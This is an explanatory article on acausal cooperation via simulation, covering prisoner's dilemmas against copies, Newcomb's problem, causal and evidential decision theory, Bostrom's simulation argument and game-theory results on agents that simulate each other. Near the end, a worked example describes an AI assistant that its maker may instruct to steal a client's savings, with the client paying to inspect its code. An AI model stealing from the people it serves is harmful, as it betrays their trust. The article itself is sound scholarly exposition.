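# Acausal cooperation via simulation: pacts that reward their adherents across universes

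## The ideas the argument is built from

Acausal cooperation via simulation is a proposed way for agents who can never affect one another to keep a pact. Some of them run detailed computer simulations of whole worlds, including the inhabitants, and reward the inhabitants who follow the pact. The proposal draws on decision theory, the philosophy of probability and speculation about what very advanced civilisations could compute.

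A hypothetical civilisation has turned planets into computers. Its physicists have looked for signs that somebody runs their universe and have found none. One party proposes using a hundredth of the computing power to simulate other worlds and give long, happy afterlives to the inhabitants who go on to do the same for worlds of their own. The beneficiaries would be strangers, but the party's motive is self-interest. The civilisation cannot rule out that it lives in a simulation, and if civilisations in its position generally decide to reward such inhabitants, then whoever runs its own world has probably decided to do so too. However, it cannot contact any simulators, and they may have made their decision long ago. Does the civilisation have a reason to run the simulations?

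A host is a universe that runs a simulation, a simulant is an agent who lives inside a simulation, and a top-level universe is one that nobody simulates. Philosophers used much smaller problems to work out the harder ideas, which concern how one agent's choice can bear on another's without causing it.

### The prisoner's dilemma, and the same game against a copy

RAND Corporation researchers Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma around 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985) uses a cash version in which two players who cannot communicate each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives your winnings.

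| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $3 | $0 |
| You defect | $5 | $1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get $5 by defecting and $3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting pays more either way, so it is the dominant strategy. Two players who follow this reasoning get $1 each, although both could have had $3. Any four payoffs ranked in the same order give the same result. The game has only one round, which matters because players in a repeated game can punish a defector in later rounds, and agents in separate universes can't.

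Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of you, with the same memories and habits of thought, in an identical room. Nothing passes between the rooms, yet whichever choice you make, you can be almost certain that the copy makes the same one. You can therefore set aside the $5 and $0 outcomes and compare $3 for cooperating with $1 for defecting. *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, a short entry on a version with larger payoffs, likens the players to two calculators. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees one show 4 for 2 + 2 knows what the other shows for the same sum.

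Philosophers disagree about what follows. Paul Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, discusses the game between "psychological twins" and holds that defecting is still the better choice. A player's cooperation is good evidence that the twin cooperates but does not cause it, and the player would have earned more by defecting, whatever the twin does. Other writers speak of acausal influence, a non-causal dependence between one agent's choice and events elsewhere. The disagreement is over whether this dependence counts as influence.

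The dispute can arise even when the copy is imperfect. Suppose the other player matches your choice with probability r, whichever choice you make. If you treat your choice as evidence of theirs, the expected payoff is 3r dollars for cooperating and r + 5(1 − r) dollars for defecting, so cooperating is better when r exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent (own calculation).

### Superrationality

Hofstadter, an AI researcher, thought that the players need only share a capacity to reason and don't have to be physically alike. In 1983 he wrote to twenty friends and proposed a single round of the game above, in which each friend would send back one choice, C or D, to be played against each of the other nineteen. Each friend would get $57 if everyone sent C and $19 if everyone sent D.

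Hofstadter compares the game to arithmetic. Two pupils in different places will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39, without communicating. If reason likewise settles what to do in the game, it settles it for all twenty players, and each can work out in advance that they will all choose the same way. Each player then only has to ask which shared choice is better for them, and universal cooperation pays each player $57 while universal defection pays $19. Hofstadter adds that the argument still holds if the other players' replies are already sealed on the table. A pupil who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 at the last moment will now expect the other pupils' sealed answers to be 39 too, even though her correction didn't change them.

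In his account, this requires each player to be rational and to rely on the others both to be rational and to rely on everyone else in the same way, without end. He calls such reasoners superrational and defines them recursively, as thinkers who take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers.

Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and received $43 each, while six cooperated and received $15 each. Some of the cooperators had what Hofstadter thought were the wrong reasons. One flipped a coin, and another did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. Sidney Nagel, who lost sleep over the question, defected because his choice could not affect what the others did. The result is evidence against relying on superrationality among clever people who have had no chance to discuss it. It does not weaken Hofstadter's argument, which concerned players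 who all understand the reasoning and know that the others understand it too.

A second game, which Hofstadter credits to the logician Bob Wolf, shows that this condition is fragile. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everybody gets $1,000, but if anyone pushes, those who held back get nothing. Doubt can give players a reason to push even though holding back looks like the obvious choice, because each can imagine one hesitant player and realise that the others are imagining one too. Hofstadter calls this process reverberant doubt. If each of the other nineteen holds back independently with probability p, the expected payoff from holding back is $1,000 × p¹⁹, which exceeds the sure $100 only when p is above roughly 89 per cent (own calculation). There is much more room for doubt in a pact whose members must also guess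 whether the others exist.

### Newcomb's problem

In 1969, the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast your choice and put in the million only if it predicted you would take the opaque box alone, and you know all this when you choose.

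| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things stand. It calculates the value of an act by multiplying the value of each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the act, then adding the results. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100. Then taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so EDT recommends taking one box. With these payoffs, it does so whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent (own calculation).

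Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose effects are best in expectation. In Newcomb's problem, your choice can't change whether the $1,000,000 is in the opaque box. If q is the probability that it is there, taking only the opaque box is worth q × $1,000,000 in expectation. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so CDT recommends taking both.

In defence of taking one box, Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* notes that people who do so tend to end up rich, and a theory of rational choice that leaves its followers poor looks suspect. Causal theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrationality. Weirich describes a partial reconciliation. On this account, someone who expects to meet such a predictor does well to cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition causes the favourable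 prediction, but leaving the $1,000 behind is still irrational when the time comes to choose.

A prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself closely resembles Newcomb's problem. The copy's decision takes the place of the predictor's forecast, and cooperating, like taking one box, is a sign of a good outcome but does not cause it. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) argues that the two puzzles are the same, since a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. So a person who takes both boxes will generally also defect against a copy. The standard Newcomb problem does not specify how the predictor makes the forecast, and a predictor that simulates the player raises its own difficulties.

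### Choosing a policy in advance

A third group of views, logical decision theories, starts from the procedure an agent uses to decide. *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, states the principle that an agent should decide as though choosing the output of its own decision algorithm. The predictor's forecast and the player's act both depend on that output, so the player takes one box. An updateless agent also follows the policy it would have picked before learning its own situation, even when, given what it has since learned, following that policy leaves it worse off.

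Another of Hofstadter's inventions is an example, although he does not use the term. A trillionaire offers a billion dollars to twenty people who cannot confer. The prize goes to whoever sends a telegram, provided that exactly one person does. Nobody wins if all twenty send one or if all abstain. If they all reason alike, the best common policy is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send the telegram only on one chosen face, which gives each player a chance of just under 2 per cent of winning.

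If your die comes up wrong, you are certain to get nothing by abstaining. If the other nineteen keep to the policy, there is a chance of about 38 per cent that none of them rolled the chosen face (own calculation), and in that case you would win the billion by sending a telegram. An updateless agent still abstains, because if all twenty had a policy of sending a telegram even after a bad roll, it would have been certain from the start that nobody would win. Hofstadter argues that anyone who ignores the die after a bad throw never decided to abide by it.

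The civilisation in the opening scene could face the same test. If it found proof that it was in a top-level universe, it would know that no reward was coming, but an updateless civilisation might keep rewarding its simulants anyway.

### The simulation argument

The best-known reason to take seriously the idea that we live in a simulation comes from Bostrom's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). Bostrom assumes that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail. He estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations per second. Such a computer could therefore simulate that whole history in one second with less than a millionth of its capacity. Bostrom calls this an ancestor simulation,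 meaning a simulation of a civilisation's own past in a universe with the same physics.

Let f_p be the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive to a "posthuman" stage, at which they command such machines. Let f_I be the fraction of posthuman civilisations with the wish and the means to run ancestor simulations, and N_I the average number that each of these runs. For every original history there are then on average f_p × f_I × N_I simulated ones. If each history contains the same number of people, the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who are simulated is

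f_sim = (f_p × f_I × N_I) / (f_p × f_I × N_I + 1)

The computing estimates make N_I enormous. Even if only one civilisation in a hundred survives and only one survivor in a hundred is interested, a million simulations apiece would put f_sim at 99 per cent (own calculation). So at least one of three propositions has to be true:

- almost no civilisation at our level reaches the posthuman stage (f_p ≈ 0);
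- almost no posthuman civilisation runs ancestor simulations (f_I ≈ 0);
- almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation (f_sim ≈ 1).

Bostrom does not conclude that we are simulated. He suggests dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three.

Self-locating uncertainty is not knowing which of several indistinguishable agents you are, for example the original or a simulated copy. Bostrom gives a rule for getting from the fraction of such agents who are simulated to the probability that you are. If you know that the fraction is x, and have no evidence about which group you belong to, you should give probability x to being simulated. He compares this to a stretch of DNA that x per cent of the population carries without any outward sign. Until you have a test, you should be x per cent confident that you carry it, however much you differ from other people in other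 respects.

Near the end of the paper, Bostrom comes close to the pact of the opening scene. If nobody can be sure of being in the top-level universe, which he calls the bottom level of reality, everybody has to consider that simulators may reward or punish their conduct. Even the unsimulated civilisation therefore has a motive to behave well, which strengthens everyone else's motive. A causal decision theorist can accept this much, because if a simulator rewards good behaviour, a simulant who behaves well causes the reward. Bostrom does not say why simulators would spend resources on rewards, though they would have a reason if rewarding simulants were itself part of the conduct that earns a reward. He also notes that simulating a posthuman civilisation, with all its computers, might take so much computing power that simulators would switch a world off just before it reached that stage.

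### Measure and acausal trade

The worlds in the opening scene have their own physics, so Bostrom's formula does not cover them. Counting observers may not work either. If every possible universe exists, there may be infinitely many simulated and infinitely many unsimulated observers, and the fraction who are simulated then has no definite value. Writers on the subject therefore use a measure, the weight given to a universe or an observer when probabilities are spread over everything that exists.

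The choice of weights can reverse the conclusion about whether a civilisation is probably simulated. Suppose one universe, with weight 0.9, contains a single civilisation, and another, with weight 0.1, runs five exact simulations of it. If all six count equally, the probability of being simulated is five in six, or 83 per cent. If each is weighted by the measure of its universe, the simulations total 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 against 0.9 for the original, so the probability is about 36 per cent (own illustration).

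Acausal trade is an exchange between two parties who cannot communicate, in which each does what the other wants because it expects the other to do the same. The parties need not resemble each other or want the same things, but each has to form a view of whether the other exists, what it wants and how it will decide. An ordinary swap has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each does best by keeping their own cap while the other hands one over. Suppose each values the other's cap at k times their own, and the probability that Rose gives up her cap is higher by d if Bill gives up his. By evidential reasoning, Bill then expects to gain from giving up his cap only if d is greater than 1/k (own calculation). If k is 100, for example,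 d only has to exceed one per cent. For a causal decision theorist, d is zero because Bill's act has no effect on Rose's, so no value of k is large enough.

In the pact of the opening scene, however, the civilisation rewards its simulants, who can give it nothing back, and hopes to be rewarded by a host that gains nothing from it, so there is no swap. Adopting this policy has to raise the probability that a host somewhere above has adopted it too, and the reward counts only in proportion to the probability that there is a host at all.

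## Newcomb's problem when the predictor simulates you

The case for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem assumes that you choose after the predictor has either filled the opaque box or left it empty. But suppose the predictor made its prediction by simulating you in detail. The simulated chooser deliberates as you do, in what looks like the same room, and believes it came in from the street to win money. While you deliberate, you can't tell whether you are the real chooser or the copy. If you are the copy, the predictor has not yet filled the real opaque box, and your choice determines whether it will.

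The statistician Radford Neal and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached this idea independently. Aaronson published it in a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) acknowledges the post and adds that the journal *Mind* had rejected a paper of Neal's on the subject twenty years earlier. David Lewis wrote in 1979 that the best way to predict a choice would be to build a replica of the chooser, but he did not consider that the chooser might be the replica.

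Aaronson and Neal both think that a very accurate predictor would have to simulate you. Aaronson's *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) calls this prediction task "you-complete", meaning that anything able to do it reliably must contain a model of you so detailed that it amounts to another copy of you. Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) points out that your decision may depend on whether you recall some memory or your pencil lead breaks halfway through a calculation. To be right 9,999 times in 10,000, the predictor would have to simulate your thoughts and surroundings closely enough to catch such things.

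The argument also depends on functionalism, the view that whatever reproduces the workings of a mind has that mind's experiences. Someone who thinks a simulation would feel nothing can rule out being one, and then faces the ordinary problem. Another obstacle is that nobody can copy a quantum state exactly without disturbing the original. Neal suspects that even the best possible simulation of some people would often choose differently from them. A program on a digital computer is much easier to duplicate, though he leaves open whether the right choice for a program is also the right choice for a person.

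### The sum at even odds

Suppose the predictor runs one simulation, and you think you are equally likely to be the copy or the real chooser. If you are the real chooser, taking one box costs you $1,000, whatever the opaque box contains. If you are the copy, taking one box puts $1,000,000 into the real opaque box, and the real chooser gets it whether they take one box or two. The advantage of taking one box, counting only effects, is

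½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

So CDT now recommends taking one box, as long as your credence in being the copy is above 1 in 1,001 (own calculation).

Neal shows that CDT's $499,500 margin in favor of taking one box does not depend on the predictor's accuracy. CDT holds the other chooser's decision fixed and considers only what your decision causes, so it doesn't matter how often the two agree. EDT also recommends one box, but by a margin of $999,000 × R, where R is the probability that the two choices match. With a perfect simulation, that is twice the causal margin, because EDT also treats your choice as evidence of what the other chooser does.

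Only the real chooser receives the money. The copy gets nothing, and Neal presumes that it stops existing soon after it chooses. The calculation therefore depends on the copy caring about money that the real chooser will spend. If the copy doesn't care, its choice makes no difference to anything it wants, so you should decide as if you were the real chooser, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes.

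Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, because the copy's thoughts are nearly identical to the real chooser's and it is never sure that it isn't the real chooser. He also doubts that the attitude is coherent. People change from minute to minute, so someone who cares only about themselves, and not about people who closely resemble them, would have no reason to care about their own future self. That argument won't persuade a reader who thinks that they will become their future self and that the copy will never become the real chooser. However, very little concern is enough. At even odds, the copy only has to value the real chooser's dollars at more than a thousandth of its own (own calculation). And if the chooser meant all along to give the winnings to charity, as Neal suggested in 2006, the copy wants the charity to have the money just as much as the chooser does.

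In the opening scene's pact, the simulants themselves receive the reward, so a simulant who complies to earn an afterlife doesn't need to care about anyone outside the simulation.

### A predictor that simulates on the toss of a coin

A less accurate predictor makes it harder to say how likely you are to be the copy. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider one that is right 75 per cent of the time. They suppose it tosses a fair coin. On heads, it runs no simulation and fills the opaque box with a 50 per cent chance. On tails, it simulates you and fills the box only if the copy takes one box. If you are someone who takes one box, the box is full half the time on heads and always on tails, or 75 per cent of the time overall. For someone who takes two, it is full 25 per cent of the time.

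There is one chooser if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. The Sleeping Beauty problem has the same structure. Experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, using a drug to erase her memory of the first waking before the second. Philosophers disagree about what probability she should assign to heads when she wakes.

Halfing is the view that the answer is still one half. She knew beforehand that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Applied to the predictor, this view gives tails probability 1/2 and divides it equally between the real chooser and the copy, so your credence in being the copy is 1/4.

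In the Sleeping Beauty problem, thirding is the view that your credence in heads on waking should be 1/3, because if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, only a third of all wakings would follow heads. In the predictor case, you could be in any of three equally common positions: the real chooser after heads, the real chooser after tails, or the copy after tails. Thirding therefore gives you a credence of 1/3 that you are the copy.

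The advantage of taking one box under each view is as follows (own calculation).

| | Credence in being the copy | CDT advantage of taking one box |
|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/4 | ¼ × $1,000,000 − ¾ × $1,000 = $249,250 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000 ≈ $332,667 |

With these payoffs, the choice between thirding and halfing makes no practical difference, but it does if the transparent box holds $400,000. Before anyone enters the room, a policy of taking one box is then worth $750,000 on average, and a policy of taking both is worth $650,000. A chooser who reasons causally and accepts thirding calculates that taking one box is better by about $67,000, and so follows the better policy. A chooser who accepts halfing calculates that taking one box is worse by $50,000, and so takes both (own calculation).

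Thirding does better here because it gives each position a weight proportional to how often a chooser can expect to occupy it. The coin-toss case has 1.5 choosers on average, and 1.5 times $332,667 is $499,000, the difference between the two policies when the transparent box holds $1,000 (own calculation). The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a general result of this kind in 1997. If all the dependence in a problem comes from exact copies of the agent, a causal reasoner with thirding credences can always accept the policy that is best in advance.

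### Dependence without a simulator

Cooper and colleagues ask whether this method still works when another agent tends to behave as you do but nobody has been simulated. Can you treat the dependence between your behavior and the other agent's as if it came from simulations, and so give a causal reasoner a reason to follow the best policy?

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins called Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora makes her choice twice, with a drug to erase the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. She may leave her choice to chance, and she believes that if she cooperates with probability p, then Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

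F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Simulations can produce the same formula, although this case doesn't appear to involve any. On each occasion, Theodora could run three simulations of Dorothea, then do what most of them do with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. The two occasions would involve six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so under thirding Dorothea would have credence 6/7 in being a simulation.

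A causal reasoner can settle on a policy if she sees nothing to gain by departing from it when she expects to follow it. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. Dorothea has three ratifiable policies: never cooperating, cooperating about 36 per cent of the time, and cooperating about 88 per cent of the time. The 88 per cent policy is the best of all the policies open to her, with an expected payoff of about 2.19. Never cooperating yields 2.08, and the 36 per cent policy yields 1.68 (own calculation), the lowest expected payoff of any policy.

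So the method makes the best policy acceptable to a causal reasoner, but it doesn't rule out worse ones. Never cooperating is also ratifiable, because one simulation can't change the majority among three when the other two defect. If Dorothea is sure that every version of herself will defect, her cooperation has no effect if she is a simulation and lowers her payoff by 2 if she is real. Low expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling, even when everyone would prefer the cooperative outcome.

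The theorems show that an exact model in terms of simulations exists if and only if the other agent's behaviour is a polynomial in the probabilities of your actions that can be written without negative coefficients. Dorothea's formula meets this condition once some of its terms are rewritten using 1 − p. Many dependences do not, including the one in a second version of the twins' game, which involves a square root.

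If the dependence is continuous (has no sudden jumps), models with enough simulations can approximate it as closely as you like. Some sequence of ratifiable policies in these models approaches the best policies in the original problem. Unfortunately, if the series of models is chosen oddly, sequences of ratifiable policies also approach many bad policies.

If the dependence is also differentiable, so that it has a definite slope at every point, you only need to model how the other agent's behaviour would respond to a small change in your policy. Cooper and colleagues also give a way of assigning the credences directly, without any simulations in the model. A policy is then ratifiable exactly when no small shift towards any action would, to a first approximation, raise the payoff expected in advance, so the best policy is always ratifiable.

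The method can fail when a small change in your policy makes the predictor's response jump. In another of their examples, a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if it foresees any chance, however small, that you will drink it. You value good wine at 1, going without at 0 and poisoned wine at −100, so the best policy is never to drink. But if you expect to follow that policy, you expect the wine to be safe. If you are the real drinker, you gain 1 by drinking. If you are the predictor's model of you, your choice makes no difference, because you expect the real drinker to abstain. CDT therefore recommends drinking, and the best policy is not ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues prove that no theory of self-locating belief can fix this if it gives some credence to being any exact copy that exists, lets the copy's action follow yours, and gives no credence to situations that never arise. They also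 show that the results fail if an agent's instances do not randomise independently.

These results show which beliefs would justify good policies, but not whether anyone should hold those beliefs. Dorothea, for example, knows that Theodora is her sister and isn't running three copies of her. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with anything that behaves exactly as it does, whatever goes on inside. That is a much stronger claim than functionalism about detailed simulations. In one of Neal's cases, the predictor does quite well by consulting church membership lists and bowling scores, and it is hard to believe that you might be part of that process.

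### Three meanings of influence

An agent's choice might influence something elsewhere in three senses, and the arguments for one-boxing use different ones.

On the simulation reading, the copy's choice affects the box through ordinary causation, because the predictor observes that choice before filling the box. One participant in the online forum discussion *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* objects that this is backward causation in disguise, since the predictor acts before the agent decides. Another replies that you may be the simulation, in which case you act before the predictor does. This reply is correct for the copy, but the real chooser still has no effect on the box. CDT recommends taking one box only because you don't know which of the two you are.

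Evidential influence is the relation that EDT relies on, in which your choice is news about what similar agents choose. It needs no simulation.

The remaining sense is shared computation, which the logical decision theories rely on. Cooper and colleagues associate it with Gary Drescher, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, among others. On the simulation reading, the agent is either in the simulation, where it can affect the forecast, or in reality, where it can affect the real act. On the shared-computation view, the agent settles the output of its decision procedure and so affects both at once. With a perfect predictor, taking one box is therefore better by $999,000, the same advantage as under EDT (own calculation).

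A medical example shows how shared computation differs from evidence. Suppose a lesion causes cancer and also makes people more inclined to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is then evidence that you have the lesion, so under a simple application of EDT you should abstain. Almost everyone thinks this is wrong. On the shared-computation view, you may smoke, because the lesion was there before you deliberated and does not run your decision procedure. Defenders of EDT also conclude that you may smoke. Their argument, the tickle defence, is that once you have noticed your desire to smoke, the act itself gives you no further evidence about the lesion.

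The pact in the opening scene needs more than a causal connection. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's rule is given as part of the puzzle, but the civilisation can't take the host's policy for granted. For the civilisation's decision to bear on whether a host has such a policy, the decision must either be evidence about the policy or come from a computation that the civilisation and host share.

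### Whether the non-causal kinds count

Causal theorists deny that either of these is influence. Neal accepts one-boxing when the predictor runs a simulation but rejects it when the predictor relies on statistics about people like you. In the statistical case, he argues, your choice and the forecast are correlated because they have common causes, such as your upbringing or books you have read. Your choice is evidence about those causes but cannot change them, so he sees no reason to give up $1,000.

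He supports this with what he calls the impersonal Newcomb problem. The predictor studies a sample of some population and finds that 80 per cent of people make the same choice, but doesn't reveal which. If the majority takes one box, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in every participant's opaque box; otherwise it leaves them all empty. A participant who regards herself as typical should think it 80 per cent likely that the majority chooses as she does. Under EDT, taking one box then has an expected value of $800,000 and taking both has an expected value of $201,000 (own calculation). Yet all the opaque boxes have the same contents, so people who take both always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one, and nobody can defend one-boxing by saying that one-boxers end up richer. Neal thinks that an ordinary prisoner's dilemma resembles this problem more than the standard one, since the other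 player's choice isn't a forecast of yours in particular.

Neal gives a further argument, taken from the philosopher John Pollock, in which the common cause is a gene you can be tested for. Whichever variant the test shows, you should then take both boxes. If taking both is right whatever the result, it seems right without the test too.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, replies that the test changes the problem, because after it your choice is no longer a symptom of what is in the box. Anyone who assumes that this change makes no difference is assuming that only causal connections matter, which is the point in dispute. Ahmed also argues that two players may share a process of deliberation whose outcome neither can foresee. Introspection then can't replace the genetic test, because a player can find out how the process ends only by deciding.

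Ahmed's second argument is most persuasive for exact copies. A causal theorist compares your options while holding the copy's choice fixed, and so considers a case in which you defect and the copy cooperates. If you and the copy run the same deterministic procedure on the same inputs, that case is impossible. The causal theorist can reply that this gives you no power over the copy. The two sides then disagree only about which facts should guide a choice.

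Neal also objects to treating the chooser and the simulations as a single person who must always act alike. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, and every version of you can randomise. Always taking one box earns $1,000,000. If each version instead takes both boxes about one time in 6,000, the expected payoff rises by eight cents, because the real chooser occasionally picks up the extra $1,000 and two simulations very rarely take both boxes in the same run. This counts against the idea that every version must perform the same act. It doesn't count against the idea that one decision procedure sets the policy for all four versions, since Neal's calculation assumes that they follow the same policy.

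The shared-computation view applies less strongly to agents who are merely similar. A civilisation and its host might have different bodies, histories and laws of physics. At most, we could expect them to share the reasoning about whether to reward simulants, and the strength of any non-causal argument for the pact depends on how closely that reasoning matches.

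## Two players who watch simulations of themselves

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, proves that two players can cooperate even if their reasoning has nothing in common, provided a machine shows them simulations of their own game. The players are two AI agents in a prisoner's dilemma that is played once. Because the agents are programs, the machine can run exact copies of them. Each agent wants the highest payoff in the real game. A simulated agent receives no payoff itself and cares only about its real counterpart's payoff.

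### Why one simulation is not enough

Suppose the device simulates the game once, and the real players watch the result before they choose. They know they are real, because the simulated players have nothing to watch. Nobody will see their choices in time to respond, so each real player does better by defecting, whatever the opponent does. Even if both had planned to cooperate after seeing the simulated opponent cooperate, each would have a reason to abandon that plan. The simulated players can work this out too, so they know that cooperating would achieve nothing.

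Mutual defection in the real game is therefore still the only outcome of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The game is like a two-round prisoner's dilemma in which only the second round counts.

In this version, the simulated players have the same device. They watch a simulation before choosing, the players in that simulation watch another, and so on. Each time, the device has a 1 per cent chance of not running a simulation, which keeps the chain from going on forever. When that happens, the players at that level must choose at once. The players one level up see what they did and then make their own choice. The results pass upwards in this way until the real players have seen everything and choose last. The chain contains 99 simulations on average (own calculation).

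A player at any level sees all the games below and none above. If you have just watched forty games, you could be real or in the forty-first game on somebody else's screen. A choice that looks final may therefore determine what the opponent does in reality.

### The equivalence with a repeated game

Kovařík and colleagues prove that their game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which players remember every earlier round. The discount factor, which sets how much each round's payoff counts compared with the round before, equals the probability p that the device runs a simulation. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round.

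Any pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both games, even though the repeated game has payoffs in every round and the device's game has them only at the real level. The real players watch exactly k simulations with probability pᵏ(1 − p), since the device must provide a simulation k times and then not provide another. In the repeated game, the round that follows k others has the same weight, once the weights are scaled to add up to one. The theorem also covers other games and more than two players.

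With a 1 per cent refusal chance, the discount factor is 0.99. Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Suppose both players use a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until they see anyone defect and defecting from then on. You have seen only cooperation so far. If you cooperate, your real self gets 3. If you defect, there is a 1 per cent chance that you are real and get 5. Otherwise, the players above see your defection and defect all the way up, and your real self gets 1. The expected payoff from defecting is

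0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − p) + p, or p ≥ 0.5 (own calculation). So grim trigger would hold even if the device refused half the time.

The players don't have to settle the Sleeping Beauty dispute to work this out. A player who has watched forty simulations knows that exactly one level of the chain fits that description, so no two copies are in the same position when they choose. Kovařík and colleagues show that thirding and one version of halfing both give the player a 1 per cent chance of being real. Another version of halfing gives a different probability, but it also gives odd results in ordinary repeated games.

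The proof requires the number of simulations to be unlimited or uncertain. If everyone knows that the device never runs more than a hundred, players who have watched a hundred know that they are real and defect. Players who have watched ninety-nine can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate either, and the same reasoning applies in turn to players who have watched fewer. If the limit is unknown, grim trigger can survive, provided that players still think it at least as likely as not that somebody is watching them, however many simulations they have watched (own calculation). Real computers are finite, so members of a chain of simulated universes could rely on this argument only if they were similarly uncertain about the limit.

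### Unfair agreements

Because of this equivalence, the folk theorem for repeated games applies here too. If the refusal chance is low enough, any average payoffs the players could achieve are the exact payoffs of some equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold them down to. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always get at least 1 by defecting, so an agreement has to offer each player only slightly more than 1.

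Grim trigger can therefore enforce extortion. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, one player has to cooperate while the other defects whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten. With a 1 per cent refusal chance, the victim expects about 2.7 and the other player about 3.2. If the victim instead always cooperates and the other player defects at three levels out of every five, they expect about 1.2 and 4.2. The victim still does better by complying, because refusing to comply brings at most 1.04 (own calculations). Mutual defection at every level is also an equilibrium.

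Kovařík and colleagues expect that in practice the device would usually help everyone. Players have to hand their decision to a program the device can run, and they would presumably do so only if they expected to gain. This would rule out agreements that are worse than the default of mutual defection, which gives each player 1, but not an agreement that leaves the victim with 1.2. Also, a simulated civilisation cannot refuse before its host starts running it.

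### Paying to simulate someone else

The joint device is free, and both players see the same screen. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other and has to pay to do so. In the main example, Alice has savings of $100,000 and could let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage them. If the assistant is honest, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed it to steal the whole $150,000. Alice expects this and declines, so neither gains anything.

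Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the assistant's code and see what it will do. Always checking would waste her money, because Bobble would then always be honest, but Bobble would steal if she never checked. In the cooperative equilibrium, Bobble steals 7 per cent of the time, so a check saves Alice an average of 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000, which is what it costs. She checks five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking. Stealing then earns Bobble an average of $150,000 ÷ 6 = $25,000, the same as being honest. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, although Alice pays for all the simulations. The equilibrium in which she walks away without checking still exists.

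Alice has to check five times in six to keep Bobble indifferent between stealing and honesty. Making checks cheaper doesn't change this rate, but Bobble steals less often. If a check costs more than $20,000, the cooperative equilibrium disappears (own calculation).

The general result covers games in which both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action in advance. In these games, except for some with ties, simulation always creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if it takes few enough resources.

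In other games, the ability to simulate can harm the simulator. In the game below, the row player chooses Up or Down and can simulate the column player. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player chooses Left, which gives it a higher payoff whatever the row player does. The row player replies with Down and gets 2. But if the column player expects the row player to simulate it, it does better by choosing Right, because the row player will see this and answer with Up. The row player then gets only 1, even if simulating is free and voluntary.

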